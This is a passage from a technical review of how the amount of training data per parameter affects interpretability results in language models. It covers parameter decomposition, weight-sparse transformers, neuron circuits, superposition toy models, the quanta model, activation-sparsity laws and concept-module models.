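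The target model has four layers and 67 million parameters, or about 28 million without embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a public text collection, for 100,000 steps of 1,024 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 52 billion tokens in total. Counting embeddings, that is 780 tokens per parameter, nearly 40 times the compute-optimal ratio. Without embeddings, it is 1,870. The loss had nearly levelled off by the end of training, dropping only from 2.72 to 2.71 over the last 18% of it, although the falling learning rate would have flattened the curve too.

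The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. The number used stayed roughly constant when the number available grew eightfold, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. This suggests that the count reflects something about the network and not just a setting the researcher chose.

Many of the pieces have recognisable roles, such as responding to coordinating conjunctions or to the word "it". In the attention layers, most pieces span several heads. One head in the second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, but in the decomposition, much of the attention to recent tokens comes from a single pair of pieces that acts across several heads. Removing that pair's contribution destroyed the behaviour in all of those heads. If this is common, a study that looks for the same head in two models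 may be comparing the wrong units.

The decomposition is much less robust than the method's name suggests. Removing supposedly unimportant pieces produced a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine random interference from circuits that aren't really in use. They think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is needed to combine explanations of single examples into an account of the whole model.

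The decomposition's accuracy is also limited. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, or roughly 92 tokens per parameter. The decomposition's error is therefore as large as the model's improvement between 92 and 780 tokens per parameter. Someone who decomposed a short-trained and a long-trained version of this model could easily miss real differences between them.

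The 12% figure, which Bushnaq and colleagues call pretraining compute recovered, by definition also depends on how long the model was trained. Late in a long run, the loss falls so slowly that a small error corresponds to a large share of the training. They warn that comparing the figure across models assumes the models are similarly close to compute-optimal.

### Parameter decomposition in larger models

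Bushnaq and colleagues describe their model as small and hope to scale the method up. An early attempt by other researchers produced poor results for VPD, though not for parameter decomposition in general. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They then gave a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one from another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For VPD's pieces, the language model succeeded 37% of the time in GPT-2 Small, 20% in Gemma and 22% in Qwen.

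Their own method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, so that each piece is switched on by one feature. It also evaluates the pieces by how well they reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD evaluates them by the model's final predictions, which may be many layers away. In Qwen, removing ASPD's pieces changed a chosen feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD's pieces.

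These results show that readable pieces can be found in large models trained on trillions of tokens, but not why VPD failed there, because the models differ from Goodfire's in size, depth, data and training length. Cao and colleagues also chose a different type of matrix in each model, and ran VPD themselves at a sparsity level they had fixed for all methods. ASPD drops VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, so its success doesn't confirm the strongest claim made for the 67-million-parameter model.

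### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Another way to make a network readable is to train it with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

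They then wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other component was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string.

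Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long nested lists, and it failed as predicted. This is better evidence for their explanation than the circuit's small size, because they hadn't used the failure to develop the explanation.

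Widening a model while holding its number of nonzero weights fixed lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size also gave smaller circuits, but raised the loss. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense transformers share recurring circuit designs at every scale. Their evidence is preliminary. It is mainly that both kinds of model predict the same tokens poorly, and that some edits transfer from a sparse model to the existing dense model it was trained to match.

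The training set had 35 billion tokens of Python, but the paper doesn't report how many of them each model used or whether the losses had levelled off. Even if it did, the ratio of tokens to parameters would depend on whether parameters set to zero are counted. A model with 1.9 billion parameters, 14.8 million of them nonzero, that made one pass over all the data would have about 18 tokens per parameter, or about 2,400 per nonzero parameter.

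In the appendix, Gao and colleagues report that a larger token budget lowered the loss but generally made the circuits bigger. They state this in one sentence, without numbers, and it concerns an unusual kind of network, but it is a reason not to assume that more training makes a model's circuits simpler. The circuit sizes in the paper therefore also depend on the training budgets used.

According to Turner and colleagues, Jacob Drori replicated the weight-sparse setup and found that the small, readable circuits can be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect how the model computes its answer. Gao and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. Freezing components at their average is a fairly lenient test, and in early experiments their circuits did much worse when "irrelevant" components took values from other inputs instead. They also showed that deleting a circuit from the complete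 model ruins the model's performance on the task. This shows that the circuit is needed, but the rest of the network may still contribute.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing tasks first. They remove one nonzero weight, find where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule is good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule must also keep working on ten new samples of text.

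By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in one of OpenAI's sparse models, and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's. The figure was 1.5% in Drori's dense model with the same architecture and training text, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Before the test on fresh samples, 12% of Pythia-70M's weights had seemed to pass on the text used to write the rules.

The comparison between Drori's two models is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to explain. The lower figure for Pythia-70M can't be attributed to its very long training, because its size and data also differ. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and they can't easily express anything that depends on more than a few neighbouring tokens.

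### Neurons in a heavily trained model

All this work assumes that the ordinary parts of a dense network are too entangled to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption for neurons. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on nearly 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked components by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and froze the rest at their average values. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all the model's preference for the correct verb. A circuit of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many features.

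Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been mixed together. Measuring each neuron's activation before that mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. The result held when Arora and colleagues found circuits without matched pairs of sentences, and they report supporting results for two Gemma models.

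They also studied two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer. So the circuits are small, and at least some of their neurons can be interpreted. A sparse circuit doesn't by itself show that each neuron has only one function, because a neuron that helps with verbs could do something unrelated on other text.

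This study examines only finished models, so it can't show that long training makes neurons cleaner. It does show that a change in measurement can make a hundredfold difference to how sparse a network looks. A contrast between an old study of a small model and a new study of a large one may therefore come from the method rather than from size or training. The study's results are also consistent with the low score for Pythia-70M's single weights, because a neuron can have a clear role even if it adds up many inputs that mean little separately.

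### Which claims should depend on training length

Some of these findings follow largely from the architecture, and others from how much the model has learned. The second kind is more likely to differ between an undertrained, a compute-optimal and an overtrained model. Longer training would be expected to change:

- The share of virtual weights that are helpful, and so the density left after pruning. It should rise as the model learns rarer patterns, at least while the loss is still falling.
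- The number of virtual weights that do noticeable harm, which should fall because training acts on them directly.
- The size of the circuit needed for a task. Gao and colleagues saw circuits grow with more tokens. Their 16-fold advantage over dense models could survive if circuits in both kinds of model grow together.
- The number of pieces in Goodfire's decomposition, both in total and at each token. Since that model is already overtrained, the open question is whether a compute-optimal one would have fewer.
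- The share of single weights or neurons with a clear role. The direction is hard to predict, because training could separate roles or give the same part more of them.

Other claims should depend on it much less:

- Interference weights exist. A 256-dimensional stream can't hold 16.8 million independent connections however long training lasts. The amount of overlap is less certain, since short training can produce something that looks like superposition in toy models.
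- A large virtual weight may have little effect. This follows from the same bottleneck, although the particular pairs, such as "IN" and "utions", may well change.
- Attention behaviours can be spread over several heads. Nothing in the architecture confines them to one, but how widely they spread could still vary with training.
- Neuron activations give sparser circuits than MLP outputs. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that directions in the mixed output lack.

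## What theory and toy models predict

No theory yet predicts how the internals of a fixed-size transformer change when it is trained on more text. Two simplified models come closest, one of how a network fits many features into few dimensions and one of the order in which it learns skills. Researchers have derived some of their implications for D/N mathematically, toy experiments suggest others, and a few rest on assumptions untested on language models.

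### The toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied a network that only has to squeeze a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The input x has n entries, and each entry stands for one feature. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

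h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has only m entries, with m smaller than n, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i·(x_i − x′_i)²

in which the importance I_i sets the cost of an error on feature i. In a language model, importance would correspond to how much a feature helps to predict the next token.

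Representing another feature lowers the error on that feature, but if its direction overlaps with those of other features, it interferes with them. Without the ReLU, extra features are never worth the interference, so the network keeps the m most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the network can cancel negative interference, and overlap adds little error when features are rarely active together. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

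Two features competing for one dimension show how frequency and importance decide the outcome. Suppose feature 1 is active with probability p₁ and feature 2 with probability p₂, and leave out the bias b. The network can give the dimension to feature 1 and drop feature 2, or let them share by pointing in opposite directions. The average losses are

dropping feature 2: I₂·p₂/3

sharing: (I₁ + I₂)·p₁·p₂/6

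Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, because when just one is active, the ReLU zeroes the negative signal it produces on the other. Sharing is therefore better than dropping feature 2 when p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂), where p₁ is the probability that feature 1 is active and I₁ and I₂ are the features' importances. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is better only if feature 1 is active on fewer than about 18% of inputs.

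When there are many features, dropping those with the lowest product of frequency and importance increases the loss least. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained this kind of network with eight dimensions on 32 equally rare features of decreasing importance. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved that sharing can reduce loss further in a close variant of the network with equally important features and no bias. For a network with d dimensions, where each feature is active with probability p, the reduction without sharing is at most of order p·d. With sharing and a cubic function in place of the ReLU, it is of order p·d³ for very rare features. The proof concerns the best possible weights, not the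 weights that a short training run reaches.

### What changes when training stops early

Elhage and colleagues also focused on fully trained networks, and left open whether superposition appears early in training or only later, when a network runs out of capacity. In the training runs they followed, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped between arrangements. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains why arrangements that use all the available capacity are stable end points of training. If training stops earlier, the network may still be in an arrangement that further training would have changed.

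Bal's audit shows how misleading an early stop can be. It included a control in which sharing had no purpose, with 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions. A converged network should give every feature its own dimension, whatever the sparsity. To check this, Bal used a measure from Elhage and colleagues:

dimensionality of feature i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The measure equals 1 for a feature with its own dimension and 1/2 for each member of an opposed pair. Bal classified features with values between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposed.

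After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features seemed to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95 and about 82% at 0.99, the two highest of the seven sparsity levels. When Bal trained these networks for 8,000 steps instead, every feature had its own dimension in all three random seeds, and the loss was close to zero.

Bal's explanation is that a rare feature appears in few training examples, so the network learns it slowly. The step counts are consistent with this. At a sparsity of 0.99, 1,500 steps give a feature as many active examples as 15 steps would if it were always active. At a sparsity of 0.95, the equivalent is 75 steps, and most features had already separated. The longer run at 0.99 was equivalent to 80 steps, and all the features had separated.

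The starting weights probably explain why the unfinished networks looked superposed. Twenty random directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions overlap, with an average squared overlap of 1/20 between any two. The dimensionality of each is therefore about 1/(1 + 19/20), or 0.51, almost the same as in an opposed pair. By this measure an untrained network would look fully superposed, so much of Bal's 82% may be left over from the random start.

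For language models, this suggests that rare features overlap more than necessary after short training. It doesn't suggest that longer training would remove superposition, because language models probably have many more features than dimensions. When Bal put 40, 80 or 160 features into the same 20 dimensions, no feature had its own dimension at a sparsity of 0.8 or above. Short training may explain some of the interference weights in Anthropic's one-layer model, but not all of them.

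Compute-optimal training would not necessarily remove the artefact either. Text contains features ranging from common to extremely rare, so a larger training budget mainly moves the problem to rarer ones. Some unnecessary mixing of features may also persist however long the model trains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can still assign several features to one neuron, and some training methods then preserve that assignment.

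Bal compared only two training lengths, so the audit doesn't show how quickly the overlap disappears. But it does suggest that anyone measuring superposition in an undertrained model should also measure it in an untrained copy.

### The quanta model

Bal's control made every feature equally common, whereas some skills in language are needed far more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on that difference. They assume that predicting text requires a large number of separate skills, or quanta, such as continuing a numbered sequence. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, so that the probability that a prediction needs skill k is

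p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)·Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

The sum over the missing skills shrinks as a power of n, so many sudden gains add up to a smooth power law.

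Two separate limits determine n. If each skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for

n_N = N/c

skills. If learning a skill takes τ examples, the rarest skill that D tokens can teach satisfies D·p_n = τ, which gives

n_D = (D / (τ·ζ(α+1)))^(1/(α+1))

The excess loss therefore falls as N^(−α) when model size is the limit, and more slowly, as D^(−α/(α+1)), when training text is. Combining the two limits requires a further assumption, and the simplest is that the model learns the smaller of the two numbers of skills they allow. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the separate derivations do not settle how the limits act together.

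### A worked example

Suppose a model has 100 million parameters, including embeddings, and each skill takes 10,000 of them, so the model has room for 10,000 skills. Suppose also that α is 0.35, close to the exponent for model size in the refitted Chinchilla formula, and that a skill needs about 2,300 examples, which makes the limits set by model size and by the amount of text equal at 20 tokens per parameter. The numbers of parameters and examples per skill are invented, but when the amount of text changes by a given factor, the proportional change in the number of skills it allows depends only on α.

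| Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Rarest skill with enough examples | Skills the text allows | Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 million | 1 in 87,000 tokens | 1,800 | 1,800 | 6.0% |
| 20 | 2 billion | 1 in 870,000 tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.3% |
| 200 | 20 billion | 1 in 8.7 million tokens | 55,000 | 10,000 | 3.3% |

The undertrained model lacks 82% of the compute-optimal model's skills, but only 2.7% of predictions depend on the missing skills. An interpretability study that traced the mechanisms the models use on ordinary sentences would therefore find nearly the same ones in both, while a study that tried to list every mechanism would find that the undertrained model lacks most of the compute-optimal model's.

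### Evidence for and against the quanta model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data made of 500 small tasks with power-law frequencies. In each task, the network had to output whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. It learned each task suddenly, in rough order of frequency, while its average loss fell smoothly. But the time to learn a task of frequency p grew as p^(−0.81) rather than p^(−1), so rare tasks took less extra time than predicted. With that exponent in the worked example, the undertrained model would have about 1,200 of the 10,000 skills instead of 1,800.

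The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 token predictions from Pythia-70M by which parameters each would change in training. Many groups corresponded to recognisable skills. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The expected exponent was −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They also found that the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, whereas a token that depended on a single all-or-nothing skill would show one drop. Such tokens may depend on several skills. They concede that learning may instead be gradual, and say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

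The exponents raise a more direct problem for D/N. With α at 0.348, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, while Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives 0.366. Under the predicted exponent, the compute-optimal D/N would rise by about 40% with each tenfold increase in compute, but under the refit it falls slightly. Michaud and colleagues had found the original Chinchilla exponents slightly closer to their prediction than to being equal, but the refitted exponents are closer to being equal.

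*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal. Both models fail when frequencies fall as 1/k, as word frequencies in natural language roughly do, because they then predict no power-law improvement with size.

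Another weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that the simple version of the theory predicts no benefit from more text once the model has filled its capacity. The refitted Chinchilla formula instead predicts that the loss of a 100-million-parameter model falls from 3.44 to 2.97 as training text increases from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can trade parameters against data. A hard capacity limit therefore looks wrong, even if skills become harder to add as a model fills up.

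Frequency alone may not determine the order of learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including one in which broad training first teaches the prerequisites for a narrow skill. It also cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learn simpler tasks before the tasks built from them. If so, a model could learn a common skill late because that skill depends on a rarer one.

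### When superposition changes the order of learning

The quanta model assumes that each skill has its own space in the network. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested what happens without that assumption, using a version of the toy autoencoder with unequal feature frequencies. When superposition was weak, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss followed the same law as in the quanta model. Under strong superposition, it represented all the features with some overlap, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of frequency patterns.

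Across four families of language models, Liu and colleagues estimated that loss falls as a power of model width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 expected under strong superposition. However, they treated tokens as the features and examined only the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. As Shi and colleagues point out, this doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also did not study how loss changes with data or training steps, so their result is not direct evidence about D/N.

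Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied how a toy network with 1,024 features learns over time. When the network had a dimension for every feature, it learned them in order of frequency and had learned about 400 by the middle of training. When it had fewer dimensions than features, it learned all 1,024 in parallel, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. If language models behave like the network with fewer dimensions, an undertrained model has rare features but represents them inaccurately.

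The experiment only suggests that conclusion, because Chen and colleagues fixed the feature directions at random and trained only the part of the network that works with them. Random directions mix common and rare features from the start, whereas a language model learns its directions and might keep common features apart. Chen and colleagues also can't yet explain why the loss falls as 1/t. But their toy network reproduces one familiar result. In a preliminary fit, the best number of trainable weights grew as compute to the power of about 0.54, which leaves the best number of steps per weight nearly constant.

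Weight decay may confound comparisons between models trained at different D/N. Liu and colleagues used it to control superposition in their experiments, and stronger decay produced less superposition. If a laboratory tunes weight decay to each run's tokens per parameter, superposition could therefore change because of the weight decay as well as the amount of text. An experiment on D/N should ideally include runs with the same weight decay.

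### Four testable predictions

These predictions compare models with the same architecture and size, each trained to the end of its own learning-rate schedule.

- Frequent skills should carry over from an undertrained model to a compute-optimal one, while many rare skills should appear only in the compute-optimal model. This follows from the quanta model if its assumptions hold. Ten times as much text should bring in skills up to about ten times rarer, except where a skill depends on others that the model hasn't learned.
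- More training should reduce unnecessary overlap, especially between rare features, but some overlap should remain as long as features outnumber dimensions. Bal's toy networks suggest this, and nobody has derived it for transformers.
- Rare features in an undertrained model should be absent if the quanta model is right, and present but inaccurate if the results of Chen and colleagues apply. A sparse autoencoder might miss a faint feature, so a fair test would also search the activations directly for features already found in the better-trained model.
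- A small model should keep gaining skills beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The simple capacity limit in the worked example implies the opposite, but that limit is only an assumption, and the continued fall in loss counts against it.

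## Controlled training runs that vary model size and data

The best way to test these predictions would be to train one architecture at several sizes, with several amounts of text for each size, anneal every run, and then examine the networks. This is expensive, and researchers have done little of it. Three recent studies come close to this design, measuring how many neurons contribute to each prediction, how well a built-in layer of named concepts works, and which layers of a transformer need an MLP. Most other controlled studies change a model's size or shape and keep the amount of text fixed.

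### How many neurons contribute

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) studied the activation ratio, the share of MLP neurons that contribute appreciably on a given token. They trained two models at each of five sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 billion non-embedding parameters), one with ReLU and one with SiLU, a smooth function that is common in current models and lets small negative values through.

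Counting the neurons with nonzero output doesn't work for SiLU, where almost every neuron has some output. Even with ReLU, it includes neurons too weak to matter. Luo and colleagues instead take n_i, the vector that neuron i adds to the MLP's output, and skip every neuron whose vector is shorter than a threshold. The relative error this causes is

error = ‖Σ n_i over skipped neurons‖ / ‖Σ n_i over all neurons‖

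Each layer has its own threshold, set so that the error is the same in every layer. A search then raises this shared error until the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) is 1% higher than with all neurons in place, a loss increase of about 0.01 nats. The activation ratio is the share of neurons that remain. In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, this ratio was 61% lower than the share of neurons with nonzero output.

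To reduce noise, Luo and colleagues found the shared error for the last five checkpoints of a run and applied it to all earlier checkpoints. The 1% tolerance therefore holds only near the end of training. An early checkpoint might lose more or less than 1%, so some of the apparent change during training could come from the measurement.

In ReLU models, the activation ratio A falls as the number of training tokens D grows:

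A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − c·D^α)

In SiLU models it rises:

A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

D is in billions of tokens, and A₀ is the limit that the ratio approaches with unlimited text. This limit hardly depends on model size. Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, it goes from 6.1% to 7.8% in the ReLU models and from 40.9% to 38.2% in the SiLU models. Luo and colleagues then trained a 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model on nearly 800 billion tokens, or about 330 per parameter excluding embeddings. Its limit was 6.48%, within the range of the smaller models.

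### The same model at 20 and 200 tokens per parameter

The published coefficients allow a direct comparison of short and long training. For the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, α = 1.01, b = −3.49, c = 0.00797 and A₀ = 0.0721, which gives:

- At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 16 and c·D^α ≈ 0.131, so A ≈ 0.0721 + exp(−3.621) ≈ 9.9%.
- At 200 tokens per parameter, D = 160 and c·D^α ≈ 1.342, so A ≈ 0.0721 + exp(−4.832) ≈ 8.0%.

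The same calculation for all five sizes gives the activation ratios below. The token-to-parameter ratios exclude embeddings.

| Parameters | ReLU at 20 | ReLU at 200 | ReLU limit | SiLU at 20 | SiLU at 200 | SiLU limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 9.3% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 9.5% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 32.5% | 38.1% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 9.2% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 33.6% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
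| 0.8 billion | 9.9% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 34.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 9.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 35.7% | 37.9% | 38.2% |

Training on ten times as much text changes the ratio by one to two percentage points with ReLU and by two to six with SiLU. The choice between ReLU and SiLU has a much larger effect. These figures come from checkpoints saved before the final annealing, which might change them.

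Model size makes little difference at equal tokens per parameter (D/N), but it appears to matter when the models are compared at equal token counts. At 20 billion tokens, the fitted curves put the smallest ReLU model at 7.4% and the 1.2-billion-parameter one at 9.8%, but the small model has had 200 tokens per parameter and the large one only 17. In a fixed-token suite such as Pythia, this difference in percentages would look like an effect of model size.

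The curves are less reliable for undertrained models because Luo and colleagues fitted them without the warm-up checkpoints. For the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the curve gives 10.2% at 2 tokens per parameter, close to the 9.9% at 20. For the SiLU model of the same size, the curve gives impossible negative values below about 1.8 tokens per parameter.

Luo and colleagues also observe that the activation ratio takes much longer to settle than the loss, and suggest that neurons are still specialising when the loss has almost stopped changing. The ReLU fits support the observation about timing. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the activation ratio has completed only about 6% of its fitted fall by 20 tokens per parameter, and about 73% by 200. Most of the change therefore comes after compute-optimal training would have ended.

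For SiLU, the timing depends on how it is measured. In the three largest SiLU models, each tenfold increase in text closes about 90% of the remaining gap to the limit, but in the refitted Chinchilla formula, the same increase removes only 57% of the loss due to limited text. The link to specialisation is also doubtful, because if using fewer neurons per token were a sign of specialisation, SiLU models would become less specialised as they trained, which seems unlikely.

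### Do small models settle sooner?

Luo and colleagues conclude that the activation ratio approaches its limit at fewer training tokens per parameter (D/N) in smaller models, because those models' fitted curves are steeper at the same D/N. But a curve can also be steep because the ratio is still far from its limit, and the remaining distance supports the opposite conclusion. To come within one percentage point of its limit, the smallest ReLU model needs about 36 billion tokens, or 360 per parameter, while the 1.2-billion-parameter model needs about 150 billion, or 126 per parameter. This calculation isn't conclusive either, because the smallest model's curve flattens so slowly that its limit is uncertain.

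Their explanation for the supposed difference is combinatorial. They assume that neurons sort themselves into groups with different functions, and that each group takes the same share of the neurons in models of every size. The number of ways to choose a group of t neurons from d is

d! / (t!·(d − t)!)

Multiplying these numbers over all the groups gives the number of possible groupings. Luo and colleagues argue that this number grows factorially with d, so larger models need much more training to settle on one grouping.

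The argument has a mathematical flaw. If t is a fixed share of d, the number of ways to choose t neurons from d grows exponentially, and its logarithm is roughly proportional to d. Specifying 100 neurons out of 1,000 takes about 464 bits, and specifying 200 out of 2,000 takes about 933, so the information needed per neuron is nearly constant. The number of neurons also grows more slowly than the number of parameters. If width and depth increase together, a model with 12 times the parameters has about five times the neurons, so at the same ratio of tokens to parameters (D/N) it gets more than twice as many tokens per neuron. On this reasoning, larger models should settle at a lower D/N.

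The assumption behind the argument has some support. Luo and colleagues found that most of the 71,549 vocabulary tokens they sampled had similar activation ratios in models of different sizes. The distribution of neuron activation frequencies was also similar overall, but it differed in the first and last layers. However, neurons that are active equally often can still do different things.

A better test would keep the number of parameters fixed and change the number of neurons. Luo and colleagues trained nine 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models with different width-to-depth ratios. Narrower, deeper models had lower activation limits, up to a ratio of about 114. Comparing how quickly the nine models settled would show whether the number of neurons matters.

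### Models with a built-in concept module

An activation ratio gives no information about what the active neurons represent. The company Guide Labs has measured something closer to meaning, in models that it designed for the purpose. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output table. The module writes the final vector as a sum of three parts:

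h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. u is a weighted sum of vectors for other concepts, which the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the output table is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

An annotation model labelled passages of the training text with the concepts they contained. Besides predicting text, the language model learned to detect those labels, use u to reconstruct what k left out, and keep u from duplicating k.

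Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with this module. One predicts the next token, and the other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. For each kind they used four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget, and the whole experiment covered three orders of magnitude of compute. They annealed every checkpoint separately, so each one can stand for a finished run. They measured four properties:

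- Concept loss is the error in detecting which named concepts a passage contains.
- Independence loss is the amount of linear overlap between k and u.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score, by magnitude, that comes from k and u instead of ε.
- Concept alignment is how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes match its name, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5.

They first fitted each property m to compute C alone:

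m(C) = e ± A/C^β

They then fitted it to parameters and tokens separately:

m(N, D) = e ± (A_N/N^α + A_D/D^β)

The sign is positive for the two losses, which should fall, and negative for the two properties that should rise. The compute-only formula explained 49% to 75% of the variation between checkpoints, and the joint formula explained 62% to 94%. The joint formula was bound to fit somewhat better because it has five adjustable constants instead of three. But checkpoints with equal compute also differed systematically with model size and training tokens.

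Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with model size, concept alignment improved mainly with training text, and concept contribution depended on both. The best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text therefore depends on the property. At fixed compute, going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter makes the model about 3.2 times smaller and gives it about 3.2 times as much text. The fits imply that this change would align concepts better with their names, but would worsen concept detection and the separation between k and u.

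In the company's largest run, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. During its main training on 1.2 trillion tokens, independence loss stayed low until the final third, then rose sharply. Concept alignment peaked in the first third and then declined slightly. Both changes conflict with the fitted formula, under which more text can improve a property but not worsen it at a fixed model size.

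The researchers attribute the late rise to two schedules that changed during the run. The model had to fill in a growing share of masked tokens, and it received the correct concept labels less often. The problem had not appeared in their smaller trial runs. A training schedule can therefore cause changes that look like the effect of training on more text.

After a further 150 billion tokens with a revised recipe, they compared the model with predictions from the small runs:

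| Property | Compute-only prediction | Joint prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' own summary, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), describes independence loss as better than predicted. It was better than the compute-only prediction but much worse than the joint formula predicted. The joint formula fitted the small models better but was no more accurate overall for the large one. The close match on concept loss is weak support for either formula, because this loss is averaged over thousands of concepts, nearly all absent from any one passage, and so stays close to zero.

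The developer of these models also designed the measures and took the measurements. Training directly minimises concept loss and independence loss, so their improvement with scale is unsurprising. Independence loss depends on the size of the vectors as well as their overlap, so a larger model could score better just because its vectors have smaller entries.

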